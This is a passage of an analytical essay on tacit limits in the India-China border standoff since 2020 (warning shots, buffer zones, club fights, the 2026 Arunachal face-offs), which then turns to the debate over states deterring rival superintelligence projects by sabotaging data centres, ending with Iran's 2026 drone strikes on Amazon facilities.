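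The first shots that the two governments acknowledged came on 7 September, south of the lake, and each accused the other's troops of firing them. *PLA 'takes countermeasures' after shots fired at China-India border* (Zhang, 2020) reports the statement by the PLA's Western Theater Command, which accused Indian troops of crossing the line and firing warning shots at Chinese border guards who were coming to negotiate. The statement said the Chinese then took "countermeasures", which it did not specify. India's reply, in *Situation in Eastern Ladakh* (Embassy of India, Stockholm, 2020), was that Chinese soldiers tried to close in on an Indian forward position and fired a few rounds into the air when the Indians held them off. It said the Indian army had at no stage resorted to "any aggressive means, including firing".

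China demanded that India punish the men who had fired. The Chinese Foreign Ministry also claimed that these were the first gunshots on the border since 1975 (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on September 8, 2020*, 2020). If Naravane remembers 30 August correctly, both governments were wrong, because the Chinese had fired two rounds that day and the Indians three. He might have confused the dates, since army sources also placed the 7 September incident near Mukhpari. But the 7 September incident was in the news by the next morning, which does not fit his remark that the media had missed the firing he described.

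The heaviest firing came on 8 September on the north bank, and neither government announced it. Indian army sources said the two sides together fired more than 100 rounds (Rediff's *3 firing incidents between India-China in last 20 days* (2020)). The Indian Express reported 100 to 200, and The Quint's *India, China Fired 100-200 Warning Shots in LAC Before Moscow Meet* places the shooting on the ridge where Fingers 3 and 4 merge. A Reuters report carried by Dawn, *Indian, Chinese troops exchanged gunshots twice last week as tensions rose* (2020), counted three incidents of warning shots since late August. An Indian official told Reuters that in all three the soldiers had fired "in the air and not at each other thankfully".

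### A second place to stop

Article VI(1) does not distinguish warning shots from aimed fire, so each of these incidents broke the firing ban if it happened within two kilometres of the LAC. Yet the soldiers did not shoot at each other. They seem to have found a fallback limit, which both sides still respect after giving up the first.

Schelling feared that rivals who lose one limit may not find another in time. Here the next limit, not shooting at people, was fairly obvious. Warning shots differ in kind from shots meant to hit someone, as a focal point requires, and they are familiar to soldiers everywhere. People on both sides drew the same distinction in public. A Chinese expert told Global Times that India had perhaps only fired into the sky this time, but that nobody could now rule out its troops shooting at people the next. The Indian scholar Srikanth Kondapalli told DW, the German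 broadcaster, that firing into the air was "definitely an escalation", even though the two sides were not firing at one another. He added that the Chinese had activated surface-to-air missile batteries.

A fallback limit, such as firing only into the air, gives both governments a chance to stop after a breach. If the only rule is "no shots" and someone fires, a soldier may reason that the rule no longer holds and he had better shoot to kill. If he expects the next shots to go into the air, he can fire into the air himself and wait. The two rounds and three rounds fired at Mukhpari look like such an exchange.

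But this limit is much harder to verify than the original one, because only the man who fired knows where he was aiming. The risk of an accident is greater on a mountainside, where a bullet fired over the heads of the men in front may pass close to others on the ridge above. If it hit one of them, the accident would look exactly like a deliberate breach.

Rules that allow "a little" firing also set no clear limit on the number of warning shots, which rose from five rounds on 30 August to at least 100 on 8 September. The rocket at a mountain peak that ThePrint described would be another escalation that did not cross the line, since nobody was standing there. Once such fire becomes routine, soldiers can use it to push the other side back, and those who want to push harder will need more rounds or heavier weapons.

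Three incidents in about ten days are weak evidence for a new tacit limit. The officials who told Reuters about it were all Indian, and both governments had other reasons to avoid killing anyone while their ministers were preparing to meet. D. S. Hooda, the retired Indian general, told Reuters at the time that distrust was now so great that the armies would struggle to return to patrols with few firearms, and that people should talk about "conflict prevention" instead of peace along the LAC.

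The original rule did survive in one respect, because neither government claimed a right to fire. India denied having fired, and China presented its own action as a forced response. Such denials are easy to make, as they were in 1967 and 1975. Naravane's reason for refusing Joshi is better evidence that the rule survived, since he cared about who fired first even though he had permission to shoot and thought he would win.

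### Moscow and the withdrawal from Pangong

The defence ministers had met in Moscow on 4 September and called for calm, which did not prevent the shots of the following week. On 10 September Jaishankar and his Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, met there as well and agreed on five points. India's text is in the Embassy of India, Cairo's *Joint Press Statement* (2020) and China's, with small differences of wording, in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *The Chinese and Indian Foreign Ministers Issue a Joint Press Statement* (2020):

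1. Both sides would follow their leaders' earlier understandings and not let differences become disputes.
2. The border troops would keep talking, disengage quickly, keep a proper distance and ease tensions.
3. Both sides would abide by the existing border agreements and avoid any action that could escalate matters.
4. Talks would continue between the two countries' special representatives on the boundary and in their joint working group on border affairs.
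5. As the situation eased, the two sides would speed up work on new confidence-building measures.

The third point renewed the firing ban, since the 1996 agreement is one of those in force. The ministers agreed to this without settling who had fired, and probably could not have agreed otherwise. But neither text mentions firearms or India's June orders, so India recommitted itself to the ban without saying publicly whether its commanders could still ignore it in extraordinary cases. The second point was more practical, because soldiers who keep their distance have less need to fire warning shots.

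Indian officials told Reuters that things had calmed down after the meeting, although the troops stayed where they were. On 6 November senior commanders met at Chushul and agreed that frontline soldiers would show restraint and avoid "misunderstanding and miscalculation", according to New India Samachar, an Indian government magazine. Both armies then spent most of the winter on the mountains.

On 10 February 2021 China's defence ministry announced that the two armies had begun to withdraw on both banks of Pangong Tso. Singh told parliament the next day that, in the north, the Chinese would stay east of Finger 8 and the Indians at their permanent post near Finger 3. In his statement, published by the Consulate General of India, Vladivostok, he called the withdrawal "phased, coordinated and verified". The earlier agreements had included a promise of verification that was never kept. Shukla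 (2021), in *Indian, Chinese troops start disengaging*, notes that the terms in effect made the ten kilometres between the two positions a buffer zone. A similar withdrawal followed in the south, where both sides stepped back from places including Rezang La and Rechin La, according to the Centre for Policy Research (2022), a think tank in New Delhi.

India therefore gave up the heights it had taken in August. Dubey complains that it did so hastily, and says that Chinese troops remained in Demchok and Depsang until October 2024. In the *Ministry of Defence Statement regarding Disengagement presently underway at Pangong Tso*, the Indian government maintained that it had conceded no territory and had prevented China from changing the status quo unilaterally. The heights may well have helped persuade China to leave the north bank, but the published terms do not show what each side demanded in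 return for each concession. Dubey's complaint is stronger for the areas the deal left out. The ministry itself listed Hot Springs, Gogra and Depsang as unresolved, and the commanders were to discuss them within 48 hours of completing the withdrawal at the lake.

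## Buffer zones, clubs and new procedures, 2021 to November 2026

After Galwan, India and China moved their soldiers apart in parts of Ladakh. Both armies also prepared for more hand-to-hand fighting, and in December 2022 they again fought with clubs, this time at Yangtse in Arunachal Pradesh. No soldier is known to have died in a border fight since Galwan, although the two armies faced each other for months in Arunachal Pradesh in 2026.

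### Buffer zones in Ladakh

India and China set up buffer zones in the Galwan valley in July 2020, at Pangong Tso in February 2021, at Gogra in August 2021 and at Hot Springs in September 2022. The Indian magazine Swarajya noted that the standoffs at Depsang and Demchok persisted after more than 20 rounds of commanders' talks.

A buffer zone keeps patrols from meeting, whereas the 2005 face-off procedure applies only after they have met. It also works without an agreed LAC, because a soldier inside the zone is breaking the rule whichever map is right. "Nobody enters" is the kind of all-or-nothing rule that Schelling thought rivals could keep. The two armies must still agree on the edges of the zone, but that is much easier for a few kilometres of valley than for the whole border.

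Both sides lose access to land inside a buffer zone. Under the February 2021 deal at Pangong Tso, both armies stay out of the stretch between Finger 3 and Finger 8, so each government keeps its soldiers off land that it considers its own. If Hooda is right that the Chinese army encroached in several parts of Ladakh in May 2020, the trade was uneven, because India gave up patrols it had made for years while China gave up a position it had only just taken. A buffer zone drawn around a recent intrusion can therefore reward the intruder, even if the intruder has to withdraw.

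In January 2023 P. D. Nitya, the police chief of Leh district, wrote in a conference paper that Indian forces had lost their presence at 26 of the 65 patrolling points in eastern Ladakh because they patrolled there rarely or not at all. Some of these points are outside the buffer zones. China has not published a similar count, so nobody outside the two armies can say which side gave up more.

Dawn reported that both sides stopped patrolling several points in Ladakh to avoid confrontations, but at the same time moved tens of thousands of new troops closer to the border. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, found that the standoff had changed patrols in other areas too. Chinese patrols had become much larger, partly because the PLA did not want to be at a disadvantage in another scuffle. Larger numbers make sense for each patrol, but if two patrols do meet, the fight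 can be much bigger.

### The patrolling arrangement of October 2024

The remaining disputes were at Depsang and Demchok, and Depsang is too large for a practical buffer zone. In his 2023 brief, Hooda suggested that in each disputed area the two sides either stop patrolling or agree on how often each may patrol. By then, local commanders in Ladakh were sharing some patrol information in advance to avoid clashes, according to media reports in Outlook India's *Indian And Chinese Ground Commanders Engage In Talks Along LAC*.

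In October 2024, India and China announced a patrolling arrangement for Depsang and Demchok. Both armies would patrol there again, but would coordinate to keep their patrols from meeting. The arrangement keeps soldiers apart with a timetable instead of a buffer zone, so neither side has to give up access to land it claims.

A timetable takes more work to keep, however. Any soldier in a buffer zone is an obvious breach, but a patrol at Depsang may be legitimate, and the other side can tell only if it knows the schedule. A patrol that starts late or is delayed by bad weather can also look like cheating. Local officers therefore have to talk often, and apparently they do. Ray reports in *1100 interactions between Indian and Chinese troops in last one year* that General Upendra Dwivedi, the Indian army chief, counted nearly 1,100 interactions between the two armies in one year, or about three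 a day. At first only corps commanders, who lead tens of thousands of troops, held these talks, but battalion and company commanders now take part too.

Soldiers at the two places pulled back and removed their tents, posts and surveillance equipment. A senior Indian officer told The Tribune that this was disengagement and not de-escalation, because the number of troops in the sector had not changed. He said India could not lower its guard "since there is a trust deficit".

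Troop numbers seem to have come down later. *India says China has scaled back troop numbers along their border* (Pasricha, 2026) quotes the Indian defence ministry's annual report, which describes a "significant reduction" in Chinese deployment in 2025. The ministry counted ten forces the size of a combined-arms brigade along the LAC and, it seems, another ten in the PLA's usual training areas. If a brigade has about 5,000 soldiers, around 50,000 remain near the line. The ministry gave no figures for Indian troops, whose deployment it called "robust" in all sectors. Both countries keep building roads and tunnels, so troops who leave can return more quickly than before.

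### Clubs, shock weapons and a microwave story

The other response to Galwan was to substitute weapons that the firing ban did not cover, such as clubs. After June 2020, both armies had good reason to expect clubs in the next fight. Indian troops at Pangong had received batons and shields even before Galwan. After the Yangtse clash, military sources told ThePrint that the Indians there had no tasers, but otherwise had "everything and more than what the Chinese had".

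The evidence for more unusual weapons is weaker. In October 2021 Apasteron, a company in Noida near Delhi, showed reporters a trident and a spiked baton that gave electric shocks, and said Indian security forces had asked it for such equipment after Galwan. The company had a commercial interest in saying this, and a prototype does not show that soldiers on the border carry the weapon.

In November 2020 Jin Canrong, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, said that the PLA had used microwave weapons to drive Indian soldiers off two hilltops in Ladakh at the end of August. The Indian army called the story fake. It also fits badly with later events. Indian troops held the heights south of Pangong Tso until the February 2021 deal, and China would hardly have needed to negotiate their departure if it had already driven them off.

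Reports of tasers are more credible, since several Indian accounts of Chinese troops at Yangtse mention them. Tasers also make the firing rule a little less clear. A stun baton has to touch its target, but a taser gun usually shoots darts, and neither government has said whether that counts as opening fire. The no-firearms practice has so far benefited from the obvious difference between a rifle shot and a blow, which new weapons could make less clear.

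### The fight at Yangtse

Yangtse is a high plateau near Tawang. In 2022 Indian soldiers held the ridge above it with six small outposts, backed by a base about 1.5 kilometres to the south. The Chinese positions were lower down, but China had built a village nearby and a sealed road that ended within 150 metres of the ridge. The two armies had brawled there in October 2021.

In the Indian account, an estimated 200 to 600 Chinese soldiers climbed towards two of the outposts before dawn on 9 December 2022. About 50 Indians had followed their approach on thermal cameras and formed a human chain to block them. An argument over patrolling rights turned into stone-throwing. More Chinese soldiers then came from behind the first ranks with nail-studded clubs, tasers and monkey fists (heavy knots on a rope). Indian reinforcements arrived within half an hour, and the Chinese retreated. The fight lasted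 about an hour.

The PLA said its soldiers had been on a routine patrol on their own side of the line and that the Indians had crossed it. In satellite images, researchers at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, found fresh paths from the end of the Chinese road up to the ridge. The paths support the Indian account that the Chinese soldiers approached the Indians, but they don't show who struck first.

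According to Indian press reports, 34 Indians and nearly 40 Chinese were injured. The army flew at least six Indians with severe injuries to a hospital in Guwahati. The Chinese number is an Indian estimate, as China has not published a figure. There are no reports of deaths or gunshots.

Several differences from Galwan could easily explain why nobody died at Yangtse, though luck may explain a good part of it too. The men had similar clubs, the place was about as high, and it was December, but the fight lasted one hour rather than most of a night, help was close, and there was no river for soldiers to fall into. The Indians also knew the Chinese were coming, and U.S. News & World Report later wrote that American satellite intelligence had helped them prepare. These differences matter because cold and delay probably contributed to many of the deaths at Galwan.

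The Yangtse clash shows that by 2022 both armies had settled into the habit of using other weapons in place of guns. They came equipped for a fight without firearms, even though the site was more than a thousand kilometres from Galwan and India had loosened its firing orders. Commanders held a flag meeting at the Bum La pass two days after the clash. India did not announce the clash until the evening of 12 December, more than three days after it happened.

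### The face-offs of 2026

The next serious trouble was farther east, in the Upper Subansiri district of Arunachal Pradesh. In June 2026 the Nah Welfare Society, which represents a local community, wrote to the district administration that the Chinese military had built camps, roads and bridges on the community's ancestral land. The society named five places. The Indian army dismissed the reports as baseless. From late July, Indian and Chinese troops faced each other near Asaphila and Taksing in the same district.

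The Tribune's *India and China hold 2 Corps Commander-level talks amid tension* (2026) reports that in August India's foreign ministry called the issues "most serious", while unnamed sources spoke of a "misunderstanding" between the two militaries. Corps commanders met on 6 September at Wacha, on the Indian side of the LAC, and the next day at Damai, on the Chinese side. Xi Jinping came to New Delhi for a summit on 12 and 13 September, so both governments had a strong reason to keep the border calm that week.

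The face-offs went on after he left. On 22 October Shatrujeet Kapur, the head of the Indo-Tibetan Border Police, said there had been face-offs "at several locations in Arunachal" and that they were continuing. He did not name China. The Indian Express calls this his first admission of the face-offs and reports that India kept large numbers of troops in the area. In response, the foreign ministry said the next day that the two countries were using their established channels to resolve outstanding issues and prevent misunderstandings (Jacob 2026, *India says Chinese deviation from established patrolling patterns disturbs LAC situation*). NDTV's *Arunachal Flashpoint* says Kapur's remarks brought a "military clash" to light, but the remarks it reports concern only confrontations.

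By late November both governments sounded calmer. *India-China military discussions, on for over 2 months, end for now* (Bhattacharjya, 2026) quotes an unnamed source who said on 22 November that "de-escalation was visible" on the ground. Four days later a Chinese defence ministry spokesperson, Senior Colonel Chen Xi, called the border "generally stable" and, in the same briefing, repeated China's claim to Arunachal Pradesh, according to National Herald's *China says border situation stable, repeats Arunachal 'illegal' part of India*. His description is consistent with months of face-offs if "stable" means only that nobody has died.

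But residents of Taksing and Gelemo, near the line, told a BBC Hindi team that they could no longer reach some of their grazing land. The team visited the district in late October and early November. One man from Gelemo, who used to guide Indian patrols, said that Chinese troops now occupied a camp where Indian personnel had been until recently. The BBC could not verify this because the authorities did not let its team go beyond certain points. The opposition Congress party took up the report on 4 December and accused the government of hiding territorial losses, according to National Herald's *Congress flags BBC report on alleged Chinese land grab in Arunachal*. Pema Khandu, the state's chief minister, had rejected the allegations in August for lack of confirmation. He later conceded that "Transgression has definitely happened," according to The Sentinel's *India-China Hold Second Round of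 Military Talks Along Arunachal Pradesh Frontier* (2026). He attributed it to the undefined border.

### Hotlines, talks and procedures

Until 2025, senior commanders of the two armies had a regular channel only in the western sector, where they had met 23 times since 2020. Hindustan Times reports that in August 2025 Ajit Doval and Wang Yi, who lead the boundary talks, agreed to set up similar channels in the middle and eastern sectors. Commanders first used the eastern channel in September 2026, more than a year later and several weeks into a face-off. At another meeting in August 2026, Doval and Wang agreed on two more military hotlines, one for each of these sectors, according to Hindustan Times.

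Hotlines could fix a weakness in the 2005 procedure, which requires both patrols to leave at the same time but provides no signal. Two commanders could agree by telephone that both patrols will turn back at noon, and call again if one side stays. They would still need orders that allow them to make such a deal, and a hotline would not help if soldiers had been ordered to stay.

Indian and Chinese commanders in the east met again from 8 November, for nearly ten days with a short break. Lieutenant General Girish Kalia, whose corps guards much of Arunachal Pradesh's border, led the Indian side, and a foreign ministry official took part. Indian Defense News' *India, China Commanders Hold Fresh Talks To Reduce Friction Along Arunachal LAC* (2026) says the talks focused on clearer rules of engagement. NDTV gives the aims as clear engagement protocols, less friction between patrols and open lines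 of communication.

The commanders probably discussed new operating procedures and may have settled some locally, but the reports don't establish that both armies have issued any. Neither government has confirmed a new text or said whether it covers clubs or firearms. The Sentinel first calls the protocols "proposed arrangements" and a few lines later "agreed arrangements", without describing any of them. Indian Defense News describes it as uncertain whether both sides will carry out all the agreed measures before winter. The Indian foreign ministry mentioned only better border management and outstanding issues, and Chen spoke of implementing an existing consensus. Bhattacharjya, writing after the talks, found little specific information about them.

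### Are the old agreements dead?

Many Indian critics think the old rules ended in 2020. Hooda writes that the confidence-building measures broke down completely when the PLA moved into several areas of Ladakh that May. They had been eroding since 2013, he says, as better roads brought more soldiers to the line. He therefore wants new protocols. RSIS also argues for new agreements, because the 1996 promise to set ceilings on troops and weapons is hard to take seriously now that both countries have sent tens of thousands more soldiers to the border.

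Kapur said his force had spent 70 per cent of a 4-billion-rupee modernisation fund on drones. The 1996 agreement does not mention drones, but its limit on reconnaissance and armed aircraft within ten kilometres of the LAC should cover many of them.

Indian Defense News reports that General Anil Chauhan, a former chief of India's defence staff, expects friction from the unresolved boundary, new infrastructure and new military technology, but still calls for "strict adherence to existing bilateral agreements". Neither government has given notice that it will leave the 1996 agreement. Both recommitted to the existing agreements in Moscow in September 2020, after warning shots had broken the firing ban. Their officers still use the border meetings that the 2005 and 2013 texts rely on.

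Both camps are partly right, because they have different rules in mind. The troop ceilings never took effect, and the general ban on force has failed repeatedly, at Pangong, Naku La, Galwan and Yangtse. But there has been no public report of gunfire between the two armies since September 2020, so the firing ban seems to have held since that month's breaches. The critics' case is strongest on territory, since none of the agreements provides a way to remove soldiers who pitch tents on disputed land and claim it as their country's. Still, if India declared the agreements dead, it would give up a firing ban that works in order to protest failures of rules that have little to do with shooting.

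### The firing ban or separation?

The two kinds of limit prevent deaths in different ways. Separation makes fights rarer, and a ban on firing makes each fight less deadly.

Indian and Chinese soldiers are known to have brawled at least seven times between 2017 and 2022: twice at Pangong Tso, twice at Naku La, twice at Yangtse and once at Galwan. Only the Galwan brawl is known to have killed anyone. In 1967, before the firing ban, scuffles at Nathu La and Cho La turned into gun battles, and India alone counted 88 dead. The written ban explains only part of the lower death toll, since soldiers had largely stopped shooting before it existed and the two periods differ in many other ways. Still, a few machine guns at Pangong Tso or Yangtse could have killed more men in minutes than hours of fighting with clubs killed at Galwan.

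The buffer zones have a good but short record. There have been no publicly known fights in any of the four since the two armies set them up. Soldiers fought at Pangong Tso in both 2017 and 2020, within the four years before its buffer zone was set up, so the lack of fights since then is probably more than chance. But the zones cover only a small part of the border, and both governments chose those places because they already wanted to calm them. Fights continued at Yangtse, which had no buffer zone. Separation in Ladakh may have pushed some of the friction east, but this is hard to show because Yangtse had seen regular confrontations long before Galwan.

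The limit on firearms has probably saved more lives than separation has, because it applied in every one of these fights and shooting would have been much deadlier. But it could not prevent the deaths at Galwan, and separation might have. If the two armies had kept out of that part of the valley in June 2020, as Indian newspapers said they had agreed to do, the tent that Colonel Babu went to remove would not have been there.

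During the face-offs of 2026, thousands of soldiers were in the area for months with no announced buffer zone between them, yet no report mentions violence. This suggests that even after Galwan, patrols can block each other without using clubs or guns if commanders keep talking and their governments want calm. But the absence of reports is much better evidence that nobody was killed than that nobody brawled. India took three days to announce the Yangtse clash, and in January 2024 citations for Indian gallantry awards revealed clashes with Chinese troops that neither government had made public. A brawl near Taksing could stay secret for years, but an Indian soldier's death would be much harder to hide because his family would hold a funeral.

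The 2026 face-offs also show that a peaceful outcome is little guide to who controls the land. If the man from Gelemo is right, Chinese soldiers took over an Indian camp without hurting anyone, and villagers lost their pasture while both armies kept to the firing ban.

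## Threats to AI data centres and the first talks on limits, 2025 and 2026

Governments that might attack each other's AI infrastructure have almost no experience from which to learn where the other side would stop, whereas Indian and Chinese soldiers had decades of patrols, brawls and border meetings in which to learn this. Three American authors published the best-known argument about attacks on AI infrastructure in March 2025. A year later Iranian drones hit commercial data centres in the Gulf, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

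### Why a state might attack a rival's AI

The argument comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the reasoning in reply to critics. If only one state had superintelligence, it could invent new weapons much faster than its rivals, perhaps including defences that made their nuclear missiles useless. Its rivals could not rely on a promise that it would use this power peacefully, and they would also be in danger if it lost control of the system. They therefore have a reason to stop the project whether or not they expect the state to keep control.

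The main worry in *Superintelligence Strategy* is that a small lead could become unbeatable through an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research on their own and design their successors. One critic is Wildeford, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he and Oscar Delaney doubt that one country could pull decisively ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a few months might be enough in a recursion. Much of the later disagreement depends on this point, and past AI progress can't settle it because people directed that progress.

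Attackers would also have many possible targets. The most advanced AI projects need hardware worth billions of dollars, in buildings so large and hot that their owners cannot easily put them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI companies remarkably lax, and think powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

The 2025 paper therefore proposes to deter such bids by threatening sabotage, a plan called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, but a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state attacks first, before its rival finishes the project. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, objects that this reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace rested on neither side being able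 to gain from striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the nuclear parallel was only a teaching aid. That is a fair defence, but it means that the success of nuclear deterrence is not evidence for MAIM.

The idea of bombing data centres predates 2025. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international halt to frontier AI development and said participating states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". His proposed strikes would enforce a rule that states had agreed on, whereas MAIM can start without any agreement because each state decides for itself when a rival has gone too far.

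### The ladder and how to keep it stable

The authors arrange the possible attacks as an escalation ladder. A state starts with the mildest measure and goes further only if its rival carries on:

1. Spying on the rival's AI projects.
2. Covert sabotage, for example by secretly degrading a training run, the long computation that produces a model.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres.
4. Kinetic strikes on data centres. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, includes the energy infrastructure that supplies them.
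5. Wider hostilities against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The ladder gives the rival several chances to back down. It also lets the attacker find out whether a mild measure is enough before trying a more dangerous one. The first four rungs are all directed at AI, and under MAIM the contest would ideally stay there.

The 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes several measures to keep deterrence between AI rivals stable. Governments should explain in advance how they would escalate and discuss which developments would trigger an attack. They should learn to distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only run consumer chatbots. They could verify where advanced chips are and let AI-assisted inspectors into data centres. They should avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that a rival would see it as a drastic escalation. They should build data centres in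 rural areas, where an attack would be less likely to kill civilians.

The siting proposal would probably save lives in an attack. But it could also make an attack more likely, because a leader who would never bomb a building in a suburb may be more willing to bomb one in a desert. The firing ban similarly made it less risky to start a brawl on the border. A government would also have to leave some of its most valuable machines exposed so that a rival feels safer, which is a lot to ask.

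### Could a rival see the danger in time?

A state that plans to interrupt an AI project has to know how advanced it is. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, argues that MAIM relies too much on counting chips, computing power and data centres. New algorithms can matter just as much, and satellites cannot photograph them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which cost much less than its American competitors, and senior American officials said it had surprised them.

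The essay describes two mistakes American spies might make. They might see China stockpiling advanced chips and report a race to superintelligence when China was only preparing a national cloud service. Washington would then sabotage a harmless project, and Beijing might retaliate. They might also miss a new model design altogether, and Washington would do nothing until it was too late. More spying would reduce both risks, but a spy who can see how a rival's best model works can usually steal it too, so the rival has a strong reason to keep spies out.

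MIRI's essay raises a harder problem, which good intelligence would not solve. If the red line is fully automated AI research, no single step towards it looks like grounds for an attack, because researchers hand over their work to AI systems gradually, a bit more with each new model. The essay compares this to "salami slicing", which India and China accuse each other of on disputed ground. It also finds the argument for inspections circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make a rival accept inspectors, but it is hard to threaten a response to something only inspectors could see.

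Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They also argue that red lines can be vague and still work, as laws containing words like "reasonable" do. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid.

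Neither comparison helps Hendrycks and Khoja's case much. A company's AI systems could start to do most of the research without anyone outside noticing, whereas a grid failure would be obvious whatever the exact threshold. Courts settle disagreements about what is "reasonable", but rival states have no court to do this. Their better point is that inspections could support earlier red lines with a wider margin of safety. In its essay, MIRI also prefers earlier lines, drawn at the making of advanced chips or at the concentration of computing power in data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. A serious drawback is that such a line would also delay many useful and harmless kinds of AI.

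### Would sabotage do more than delay a project?

Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and keep earlier versions. If a saboteur corrupts a training run, the developers lose only the work done since the last good copy. Destroying the hardware is more difficult. According to MIRI's essay, even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips are spread across many sites and companies, and operators who noticed such an attack could switch off the power to the remaining chips.

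In two tabletop exercises described in the essay, teams playing the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides carried on at a slower pace. Two exercises are a small sample, as the essay acknowledges, and players in a game do not face voters or generals. The exercises still give a plausible picture of how MAIM might work in practice, with constant low-level attacks that stop neither side.

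In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND's first response to the paper, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) had already questioned whether the threat of losing a project can deter anyone from starting it. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a state that gives up its project loses about as much as a state whose project is destroyed, so the threat gives it little reason to give up.

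The threat of sabotage deters a state from racing only if the sabotage is likely enough to work. Let *V* be what success is worth to the state, *C* what the project costs, and *q* the chance that sabotage stops it. The state can expect to gain (1 − *q*)*V* − *C* if it races and nothing if it gives up, so the threat deters it only if *q* is greater than 1 − *C*/*V*. If success is worth 100 times the cost, sabotage would have to work more than 99 per cent of the time.

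If the attackers also do other damage, *D*, whether or not they stop the project, the condition becomes *q* > 1 − (*C* + *D*)/*V*. With *V* at 100, *C* at 1 and *D* at 50, a 49 per cent chance is about enough. This is why MIRI, in its essay, expects MAIM to drift from denial, which makes a project fail, towards punishment, which hurts the rival in other ways. Punishment can make up for weak sabotage, but only by making an attack on a data centre much closer to a war.

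Real governments will not follow this formula exactly. According to MIRI's essay, a much smaller chance of losing a huge investment might deter cautious leaders. Leaders who believe their rival will race anyway are harder to deter, because for them giving up is worse than gaining nothing.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a state that could not be deterred. That state would have to spend money protecting its project, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They hope to delay dangerous projects for some years, until states can move to a more stable and verifiable arrangement. This is a reasonable case for buying time, but it is more modest than the words "mutual assured" suggest, and it depends on governments using the time to negotiate.

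### Would anyone believe the threat, and where would it lead?

Mazarr does not find the threat of large-scale strikes credible. He writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that it is hard to imagine either starting a war based on uncertain intelligence about software. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that armed forces and intelligence agencies already routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks. They expect governments to accept tougher measures as they come to understand the stakes, and regard sabotage in that situation as self-defence.

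Both sides are probably right, but about different kinds of attack. The threat of a covert cyberattack is credible because such an attack costs little and the attacker can deny it, but it would usually cause only a delay. A large missile attack might stop a project for much longer, but a nuclear-armed rival is least likely to believe that threat. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the choice could become worse over time. If companies learn to protect their projects from hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missiles will be left, which the paper calls "a dangerously unstable situation". Almost everyone recommends better computer security for other reasons, but it would remove the milder options first.

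The most serious objection to MAIM is that it could start a war. Rehman and colleagues wrote that each side would study the other's AI projects with near-paranoid intensity, which could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". According to the essay in AI Frontiers, if each government expects to be attacked as soon as it looks close to superintelligence, each has a reason to attack earlier and knows that the other does too.

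Hendrycks and Khoja say that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Without it, they argue, frightened governments would improvise, which could be worse than following an escalation ladder that both sides know. This is persuasive about the fear, since governments can fear a rival without having a doctrine. But a doctrine can make an attack more likely in other ways. Once a government announces that it will strike under certain conditions, its armed forces prepare targets and plans, and it loses credibility if those conditions are met and it does nothing.

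### Riding out an attack

Some of the critics have since proposed making AI projects so hard to destroy that attacking them is pointless. Mazarr bases his version on a different forecast, in which superintelligence comes through many small steps and arrives in some fields much earlier than in others, so no single moment would give one country total control. He proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress. They would also gather better intelligence, keep investing so that neither falls far behind, and hide, disperse and defend their AI infrastructure.

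Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also writing for RAND, draw on the Cold War for a similar idea in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to deter conflict and to keep its technology advancing through the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do.

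RAND's advice is nearly the opposite of MAIM's. Hendrycks and Khoja want data centres to stay vulnerable, and say that a state which hardens its projects and rejects negotiations confirms its hostile intentions. A government that followed RAND's advice could therefore alarm a rival that had accepted MAIM's. India and China had a milder version of this problem, because each saw its own new roads and posts as defensive and the other's as threatening.

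The choice between the two depends heavily on Mazarr's forecast. If progress is gradual, there is little reason to risk a war over any one step, and resilience is clearly the safer policy. If a recursion could give one country an overwhelming lead within months, its rivals would have most reason to fear a well-protected project. Mazarr accepts that leaders' beliefs will count as much as the facts. He sees little sign so far that American or Chinese leaders expect a sudden defeat. He also admits that promises alone would not be enough, because the two countries trust each other too little.

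### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

The first attacks on data centres to get wide attention came on Sunday 1 March 2026, while Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli attacks, and had little to do with superintelligence. Drones damaged three sites of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. According to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026), AWS said that drones had "directly struck" two facilities in the United Arab Emirates. In Bahrain, a drone strike near the third site damaged its infrastructure.

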